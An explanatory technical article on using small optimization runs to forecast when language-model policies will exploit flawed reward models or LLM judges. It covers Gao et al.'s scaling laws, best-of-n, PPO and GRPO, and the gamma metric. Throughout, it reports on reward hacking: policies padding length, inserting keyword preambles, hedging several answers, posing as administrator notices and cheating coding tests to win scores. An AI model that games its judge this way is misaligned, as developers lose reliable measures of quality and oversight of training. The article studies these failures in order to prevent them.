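# Short probe optimization runs as forecasts of reward model exploitability

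## What a probe run is and what it is asked to forecast

A probe run is a small optimization against an automated judge, which developers use to forecast a much larger training run, the target run, against the same judge. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Where no simple rule can score the responses, the judge is often another language model, which makes mistakes. Long training against such a judge can produce a model that is very good at triggering those mistakes, and finding this out only at the end is expensive. In 2020, a single reinforcement learning run on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took OpenAI about 320 GPU-days.

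### How a judge's score becomes a reward

The judge is the model whose score is the training reward, and the policy is the language model that developers train or sample from. Judges come in two main kinds.

One is the learned reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The researchers then gave a language model an extra output, a single number $r$ per summary, and fitted it to the labelers' choices through the rule

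$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the reward model scores summary A two points above summary B, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is about 88%. Adding ten to every score would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. During training, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm uses that score as the reward for the whole summary.

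The other kind needs no comparisons of its own. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers prompt an existing language model with grading instructions, sometimes with a checklist written for the task, and use its verdict. For mathematics problems, the judge typically also gets a reference answer and either accepts or rejects the response.

Either way, the score is a proxy for quality and inherits the limits of whatever produced it. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took a lot of labeling but covered only a small sample of all possible summaries, and their reward model picked up a bias towards length. They had people make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6%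 of the time. Prompted judges have similar limits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a judge whose developers tuned its prompt until it matched human labels in 80% of cases on a small subset. On the full set of repositories, the same prompt matched 51.9%.

### How optimization finds the errors

If a reward model's errors were random, selecting responses with high scores would still raise quality, but by less than the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than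 average in quality.

A decline in quality requires a further cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their own experiments to responses outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model will score length itself, and the policy will keep adding length well past the point where it helps. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with varying optimization strength and had human labelers evaluate the resulting summaries. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse as it grew stronger, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred.

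Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy also scores well on new prompts, but the score doesn't accurately measure true quality.

The exploit need not look like cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote another system's prompt, while a judge graded the rationales that system wrote. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer ended up with a prompt that began every rationale with a boilerplate preamble full of them. The preamble raised the score without adding content or breaking any rule.

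### Three ways to push on a judge

Best-of-n is the simplest probe. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all with the judge, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so there is no training to set up or to become unstable. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. However, best-of-n can only select from what the starting policy already writes.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights. It alternates between collecting a batch of the policy's behavior and taking several update steps on that batch (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). In language model training, a second network, the value model, usually predicts how much reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Because steps that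 are too large wreck the policy, PPO compares the new probability of each action (for a language model, each token) with the old one. It stops encouraging further change once the ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, for instance above 1.2 for an action being made more likely or below 0.8 for one being made less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

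Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The advantage, $A_i$, sets how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely. If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, for a reward of 1, and rejects the others, for 0, the accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets about 0.5. A lone success therefore gets a large advantage, whether the response was correct or fooled the judge. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all or none of the group succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards.

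### How far the policy has moved, and whether it got better

KL distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over responses written by the optimized policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that policy than under the starting one, and it is measured in nats. At zero nats, the two policies give every response the same probability. At one nat, the optimized policy gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the starting policy gave them, in the geometric mean.

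A short formula gives the KL distance for best-of-n from n alone, and even n = 1,000 comes to only about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further. To keep the policy near text that the judge can still grade, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with KL distance. KL distance works well for tracking a single method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because in their experiments reinforcement learning took far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to spoil them. Some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behavior a great deal.

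KL distance does not measure quality, so a study also needs a gold score to represent true quality. Researchers usually use one of three measures as the gold score.

Human labels are the most direct measure, but they are expensive and noisy. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. To avoid the cost, Gao and colleagues used a stronger reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labeled the data for training smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then scored the policies optimized against them. This makes gold scores almost free. It also removes a source of error found in real projects, where people's labels can fail to reflect what they want.

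The remaining option for a gold score is a correctness check. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. A separate rule-based program, hidden from the policy, compared each final answer with the reference. The program agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses, and the five exceptions were all correct answers in the wrong format. This is about as accurate as a gold score gets, but such a check is only possible for tasks with checkable answers, where developers have the least need for a fallible judge.

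### The parts of a probe

A probe needs an optimizer, in practice best-of-n or a few steps of PPO or GRPO. It also needs a budget, such as a value of n, a number of training steps, or a number of prompts. The budget can be very small. In the limiting case, Lyu and colleagues do no optimization and base their forecast on samples from the starting policy and a test of the judge.

Then it needs a measure of the proxy–gold gap, the amount by which the proxy score has risen more than the gold score since optimization began:

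$$\text{gap}(t) = \big[\text{proxy}(t) - \text{proxy}(0)\big] - \big[\text{gold}(t) - \text{gold}(0)\big].$$

The subtraction only makes sense if both scores are on the same scale. Scores from an accept-or-reject judge and a correctness check already are, since each is a fraction of responses. Reward model scores, however, have arbitrary units. Gao and colleagues shifted theirs so that the starting policy's average score was zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's preferences.

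The remaining part is a measure of feature drift, the change in some measurable property of the responses as optimization proceeds. The usual property is length, but others include the share of responses that open with a stock phrase or contain no working. A gap shows that something is wrong, and drift gives a hint of what. Drift is also easy to track because it needs no gold score, but drift alone is weak evidence of a problem. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues drifted towards longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, labelers still preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement was real.

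### Four questions for a forecast

People ask for "a forecast of reward hacking" as if it were one thing. A probe can face at least four questions.

- Will the policy exploit this judge at all within the planned run?
- Which of the judge's flaws will it exploit?
- When will that start?
- How badly will it go, in lost gold score or in the size of the gap?

The onset of exploitation is the training step at which exploitation first passes a threshold, and studies choose very different thresholds. Lyu and colleagues use a rise of five percentage points in the share of exploiting responses, sustained over two consecutive evaluations. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tests, requires at least half of all responses to cheat. The same run could therefore have an early onset under the first definition and none under the second.

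A probe can help answer one of these questions but not another. Deng and colleagues found some cheating in samples from a policy before any training, which is good evidence that the loophole is within reach. The amount of cheating was poor evidence about timing, since one policy that cheated more at the start took substantially longer to reach the halfway mark than another that cheated less. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it. They used this product, which they call exposure, to correctly identify the first pattern to take hold in all 12 of their main runs that had any exploitation. The forecast gave no information about the different patterns that took hold later in some runs.

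### Why testing the judge alone is not enough

A static audit, which tests the judge on a fixed set of responses without any optimization, takes less compute than a probe. Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges this way and found one that accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of 471 mathematics problems. That flaw is worth knowing about, but the audit doesn't show whether any policy will ever answer a mathematics problem with a brace.

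An invented example shows the difference. A judge for mathematics answers has two flaws. It accepts 90% of responses that pose as a notice from the system administrator, and it accepts 40% of wrong responses that list several candidate answers instead of committing to one. A static audit ranks the fake notice as the first flaw to repair. But the policy being trained never writes fake notices, and it lists several answers in one response out of fifty.

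A best-of-16 run on 1,000 prompts produces 16,000 responses, of which about 320 will be hedged. If those are all wrong, the judge will still accept about 128 of them. When the judge rejects every honest attempt at a prompt but accepts a hedged one, best-of-16 keeps the hedged one. The proxy score rises but the gold score does not, and the share of hedged answers among the kept responses grows. A developer who had only the audit would fix the fake notice problem but miss the hedging, and would then train a policy to hedge.

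The audit's findings about the judge were still correct. If the same judge were used with another policy that had seen fake notices in its training data, the order of repairs may well reverse. A probe of 16,000 responses could also easily miss a pattern that the policy writes once in 100,000, while a long target run would generate enough responses to find it.

### What a developer could do with a good forecast

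One use of a probe run is to choose between judges. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two related judges, which had accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% on ordinary answers. On hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one of three, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the judge that was exploited more often.

A developer could also patch the flaw that the policy would exploit. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited without the patch.

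If the forecast gives a time for the onset of exploitation, developers can train until shortly before it, then stop or replace the judge. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL distance, may not be a substitute. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would have, although they warn that this result could depend on their settings.

The last option is to keep the same judge and change the training recipe. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to compare different orders of the same coding problems. They then trained real models on the four orders that looked most promising, and cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

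## Fitting the curve early in OpenAI's 2022 experiments

The idea of forecasting overoptimization by fitting a curve to a run that uses little compute comes from the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had used best-of-n to test three reward models and ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and had people judge the ones each metric scored highest. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the rest of a quality curve from its early part.

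### The setup

The 6-billion-parameter gold model was the reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The prompts, from the same project, covered a broad range of tasks. The policy generated pairs of responses to each prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair counted as better. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons and held back the rest to measure accuracy.

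Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, plus two smaller ones that did little better than chance and were dropped. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Both policies were GPT-3 models that had first been trained to imitate human-written answers. The team optimized the policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way. They ran PPO without a KL penalty in nearly all cases, because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

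### The KL distance of best-of-n

The horizontal axis of the curves is based on KL distance. For best-of-n, the formula for this distance has a short derivation. Each possible response to a prompt has a value $u$, the probability that a random response from the starting policy scores no higher than it does. The best possible response has $u = 1$ and the median one has $u = 0.5$. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

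Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such draws. All n draws fall below a value $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the kept response has density $n u^{n-1}$, while a single draw has density 1. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response with value $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. With n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely and the median one 1/2,048 as likely.

KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept responses:

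$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u].$$

For a kept response, $-\log u$ exceeds a value $t$ with probability $e^{-nt}$, which means that it averages $1/n$. This gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The distance is 1.8 nats at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beyond that, every tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats, so the number of samples best-of-n needs to optimize further grows quickly.

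The derivation assumes that no two responses share a score and that each response has a negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the distance. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, and the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more general proof of the same bound.

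For long free-form answers, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that it is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. It fails for one-word answers and for judges that only accept or reject. If such a judge accepts a fifth of all responses and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the distance can't exceed log 5, about 1.6 nats, however large n is, because all accepted responses get the same score.

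### Every smaller n from one batch

Plotting a curve requires gold scores at many values of n. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, describes a method that is much more efficient than sampling new responses for each value. It starts with a single batch of N responses to a prompt, sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest. The gold score for a given n is then estimated by taking the response with the highest proxy score in every possible subset of n responses and averaging the gold scores of these responses.

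There is no need to list the subsets. The response at position $i$ wins when it is in the subset and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. This happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; \text{gold}(i).$$

On average this equals the true expected gold score of best-of-n, for every n up to N.

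A batch of only four responses can show the estimated gold score rising and then falling as n grows. In an invented example, the gold scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, in order of rising proxy score. The estimate for n = 1 is the plain average, 0.475. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 0.62. The estimate is 0.60 for n = 3 and 0.50 for n = 4, where it equals the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score.

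The estimate for n = N uses only one response per prompt, so the right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest and needs many prompts. All the points are calculated from the same samples, so an unlucky batch can bend the whole curve in the wrong direction while leaving it smooth. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies the estimator to image generators and, when responses have tied scores, gives each one the average result of its tied group.

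*WebGPT* also shows that a second reward model can provide the gold score when there is no gold model. The researchers trained one on a separate part of the comparison data and used it to score the winners. Its scores predicted human preference well for n up to 64. The researchers expected them to be too optimistic for much larger n, since heavy selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

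### The curve for best-of-n

With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial slope, the rate at which light optimization improves the responses, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement runs out. Gao and colleagues found this form by trying candidate formulas on their data and had no derivation for it.

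Later theory explains the square root. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats gold scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and proves that no policy at a KL distance of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If gold scores have a standard deviation of one, $\alpha$ can therefore be at most about 1.4. When a judge has a lower $\alpha$, optimizing against it raises the gold score by less than this bound allows, even at the start.

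The same work adds a second ceiling, which depends on the number of comparisons $M$ behind the judge. Beyond a KL distance of roughly $\log M$ minus a constant, there is no more information for further optimization to use. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by at most 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues checked the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The formula describes a gain that levels off, so predicting how steeply the gold score falls afterwards still requires the fitted $\beta$.

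The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where } R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The caption of the 2022 paper's chart of predicted peak scores mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the location of the peak, as the formula for the peak's height. The 2023 conference version has the same caption.

An invented judge with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$ shows what a probe would and would not see:

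| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.97 |
| 430 | 5.1 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.85 |

The gold score peaks near n = 430. (The formula in the caption would give a peak score of 2.25 instead of 1.01.) If a probe stops at n = 64, the gold score is still rising. Even at n = 1,000, it has fallen by less than 0.01 from its peak. At n = 60,000, the responses are no better than at n = 16.

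A developer with the n = 64 probe can still look at the gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score rises by 1.0 for every unit of $d$, the gap is already 0.50 at n = 16 and 0.81 at n = 64, so the judge is clearly overstating the improvement. The gap doesn't show when the gold score will start to fall, which the fitted curve is meant to predict.

Two points are enough in principle, because dividing the gold score by $d$ gives a straight line, $\alpha - \beta d$, which the points at n = 16 and n = 64 determine exactly. But the gold scores are noisy. An error of 0.03 in the score at n = 64, roughly the standard error of an average over 1,000 responses, puts the fitted peak at about n = 2,800 if the score is too high and about n = 140 if it is too low. A real fit would use all the values of n in between, but their scores come from the same batch and share much of its error.

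### The curve for reinforcement learning

Under PPO the gold score followed a different form:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than $d$ itself, so the gold score bends over later and more gently. The slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which reaches zero at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where } R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The KL distance of the peak therefore depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. With a ratio of 3.0, the peak lies at $e^4$, about 55 nats. Raising the ratio by 10%, to 3.3, moves it to $e^{4.6}$, about 100 nats. Under best-of-n, the same change would raise the KL distance of the peak by only 21%.

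This is a smaller problem for forecasting timing than it looks, for two reasons. First, KL distance in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so going from 55 to 100 nats takes only about 35% more training. Second, the curve is flat near its top. A developer who stops at 55 nats when the true peak is at 100 still gets 96% of the possible gain, and one who trains to 100 nats when the true peak was at 55 keeps 94%. A probe may therefore locate the peak poorly and still be good enough for deciding when to stop, as long as the curve has the assumed shape. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect judge does not always produce a rise and then a fall.

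A short reinforcement learning run also collects its data where the formula is least reliable, near $d = 0$. The formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues think it probably does not hold near there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ removes the infinite slope, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of $d$ adds a third coefficient to fit, and the best fits ended up close to the logarithm anyway.

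A developer can also use the fitted curve to estimate the gain from updating the reward model during training. If the developer retrains it on fresh data $k$ times at equal intervals, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances from each round add up to $d$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the peak of the original curve, four rounds would multiply the total gain by about 2.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to break down once the rounds get too short.

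### Forecasting from smaller judges

The coefficients also changed regularly with the size of the reward model. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both followed roughly logarithmic trends in parameter count. For PPO, the same $\alpha$ fit all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the falling $\beta$ as a smooth improvement in robustness. A developer could use such trends to estimate the peak for a large reward model from probes against small ones, without optimizing against the large one.

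Training on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a simple trend as the amount of data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of how each reached that loss. If this were true, probes would be unnecessary, but the evidence for it was weak. γ, a later metric for ranking reward models, is based on the best-of-n curve instead of held-out loss.

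### How good the forecasts were

The best evidence for the method is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the functional form for best-of-n when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new results fit the curve.

The test was still modest. Sixty times as many samples increase $d$ by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Gao and colleagues call the predictions accurate and plot them, but don't report a measure of the error. The data up to n = 1,000 may also include the peak, as they do in the invented example, and extending a curve past a peak in the data is much easier than predicting the peak. The result is therefore weak evidence that a probe stopping at n = 64 would forecast well.

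The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extended curve with the rest of the run. In the conference version, they say they chose the formula after seeing all of the data. The test therefore shows that early data can determine the coefficients when the right formula is known, but not whether anyone could have known the formula beforehand.

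"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no formula that fit the proxy score well. Under best-of-n, the proxy score looks like a straight line in $d$, but it bends slightly downward, enough to make a linear fit poor. Fitting the gold score's formulas to the proxy score gave values that were too low at larger distances for both optimizers. A forecast of the proxy–gold gap from these fits would therefore be too small at those distances, even if the gold score forecast were perfect.

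*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) models the distribution of scores directly. It assumes that the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, fits that tail to a sample, and calculates the expected maximum for larger n. The upper tails had this shape in its test case, which used 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The method forecasts the score that best-of-n maximizes but gives no information about the gold score.

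These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n selection with a small proxy chose "A sponge", the usual answer, at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

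So the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. It is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and the experiments count its errors as quality. Gao and colleagues later noted that their setup can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They also warned that reward models may share many of their errors. An exploit that both models wrongly reward does not show up in the gap between their scores.

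### From a best-of-n probe to a PPO run

Best-of-n takes less compute as a probe, but the target run usually uses reinforcement learning, so a developer has to convert results from one method to the other. KL distance is a poor basis for this conversion because PPO uses far more of it than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, so the changes accumulate.

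A developer who stops a PPO run at 5 nats because best-of-n peaked there will probably stop much too early. OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in the settings OpenAI had studied up to then, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

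The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that when a best-of-n policy and a PPO policy had the same average reward, human labelers rated their summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy was farther from the starting policy in KL distance. Their paper mentions this result without giving the data, but the result agrees with the later experiments and comes from human judgments instead of a gold model.

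A developer would therefore do better to note the proxy score at which best-of-n stops improving the responses, and to start checking the PPO run closely as its own proxy score nears that value. The match is only approximate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO's proxy score at first had to rise further than best-of-n's to bring the same improvement, but PPO later reached a higher peak gold score. These results suggest that a best-of-n probe overestimates the improvement early in a PPO run and underestimates the best policy the run can produce.

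### Whether a small policy can stand in for a large one

A probe would take even less compute if it could use a smaller policy than the target run. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A second comparison, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

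OpenAI's researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, and were surprised that it did not. One explanation they offer is that training against a reward model mainly reweights what the starting policy already does. A larger policy would then model human-written answers better without optimizing harder against the reward model.

If the result holds generally, the reward model determines the KL distance at which the peak occurs, and a developer could measure that distance with a policy a fifth of the size. But the smaller policy would give the wrong height for the peak, because the larger policy gains less. The larger policy also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, so it would reach a peak at the same distance at a later step.

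The evidence comes from two model sizes in one family, a factor of five apart, and Gao and colleagues say there may be trends that two sizes cannot reveal. Later work has not settled the matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing with language models as judges, but they measured how high the gold rating rose, not the KL distance at which it peaked. They also used a different training method, in which the policy learned from the judge's choice of the better of two fresh responses.

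Much more capable policies may break the pattern. Gao and colleagues measured errors that arise as optimization pushes a policy away from the reward model's training data. They distinguish these from errors that arise when a policy actively manipulates the reward model. They considered their models too weak for such manipulation and did not expect their curves to capture it. They suggest that it could break the trend abruptly, and they advise caution in extrapolating their results to systems capable of it. A smooth curve fitted to an early part of the run would not predict such a break.

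## Ranking reward models by best-of-n and checking the ranking against PPO

A developer choosing among several reward models may only need to know which one will produce the best policy, not where each gold score will peak. Ranking the models is easier than the forecast Gao and colleagues attempted, because an error that shifts every model's forecast by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Best-of-n also suits this task because all the reward models can score the same batch of responses.

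### Accuracy as the baseline

Researchers usually rank reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed set for which the model gives the better response the higher score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

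For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then divided the first policy's gain in gold score by the second's. If the first gains 1.5 and the second gains 2.0, optimizing against the proxy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n is easier to predict because it is more stable and stays closer to the starting policy. The PPO figure is uncertain, because a second table in the paper, on the effect of the KL penalty, lists 0.48 for the same reward models with no penalty. With a moderate penalty, the correlation in that table is 0.67.

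Reward models with similar accuracy also differed in how robust they were to best-of-n optimization. As n grew, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy when one of the ten was the gold model, but fell for nearly all of them when another was. Although accuracy is not quite the same as held-out loss, this result counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that equal loss means equal robustness.

### What γ measures

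Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, ranked 14 public reward models for mathematics by their results under best-of-n. Nine score a whole solution, and five are process reward models, which score each step. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B (a mathematics specialist) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a general assistant), each wrote 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The main gold score was whether the final answer was correct.

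Their metric, γ, compares two curves, both fitted with the 2022 parabola for best-of-n. The gold curve $f$ shows the gold score when the gold measure itself picks the response. The proxy curve $g$ shows the gold score when the judge picks. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance and $D$ as its largest value,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^D |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^D f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}.$$

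A γ of 0 means that the judge selects as well as an answer key would, and a γ of 1 means that selecting with the judge typically brings no improvement. According to their appendix, Kim and colleagues use the judge's scores only to pick responses when they measure γ. It therefore doesn't measure the gap between the judge's (proxy) scores and the gold scores, although their name for it, "degree of overoptimization", suggests that it does.

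In an invented example, a policy solves 25% of problems and a probe runs to $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples per problem. Picking samples with the answer key raises the share of correct answers by $f(d) = d(0.5 - 0.1d)$, which is 60 percentage points at $d = 2$. Picking with judge A raises it by $g(d) = d(0.3 - 0.1d)$, which is 20 points at $d = 2$. The area under the gold curve $f$ is 0.733. The difference between the curves is $0.2d$, which has an area of 0.4, so γ is 0.4/0.733, or about 0.55.

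With judge B, the gain is $d/6$. The area between its curve and the gold curve is also 0.4, so judge B has the same γ, 0.55. However, judge A is past the point of overoptimization, since its gold score peaked at about 25 samples and is now falling, while judge B's gold score is still rising and has gained 33 points.

### How well γ predicted PPO

Kim and colleagues compared γ with the accuracy each judge produced under best-of-64 and after PPO. They report the agreement as r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains. r² was high for best-of-64 and above 0.7 for PPO.

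Agreement between γ and best-of-64 on MATH500 is nearly guaranteed, because γ is calculated from best-of-n on the same problems with the same policy. For the MetaMATH policy, the published scores give an r² of 0.99. The r² falls to 0.89 on a fairer test, a set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams that were not used to calculate γ.

The PPO result matters because PPO is a different optimizer from best-of-n. Kim and colleagues ran PPO with only ten of the judges for the MetaMATH policy and nine for the Llama policy, because of limited compute and technical problems with process reward models. Across these judges, the r² between γ and PPO accuracy is 0.75 for MetaMATH and 0.82 for Llama. Best-of-64 accuracy, with no curve fitting, gives an r² of 0.72 for both policies, so a single, much smaller n provides most of γ's predictive power.

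PPO also changed the policies very little. Across the ten judges, the MetaMATH policy's accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64, but only from 26.0% to 30.2% after PPO. The process reward model Skywork-o1 beat the reward model Eurus-RM-7B by more than 20 points under best-of-64, but by only 0.2 points after PPO, which is one problem out of 500. The standard error of each PPO score is about two points, so these runs can separate the best judges from the worst but can't order the ones in between.

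### A static audit did as well

Measuring γ takes too much compute for routine use, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for a static audit that would reproduce it. One design, from the widely used benchmark RewardBench, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4 not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the MetaMATH policy, scores on this design had almost no relation to γ (r² = 0.03).

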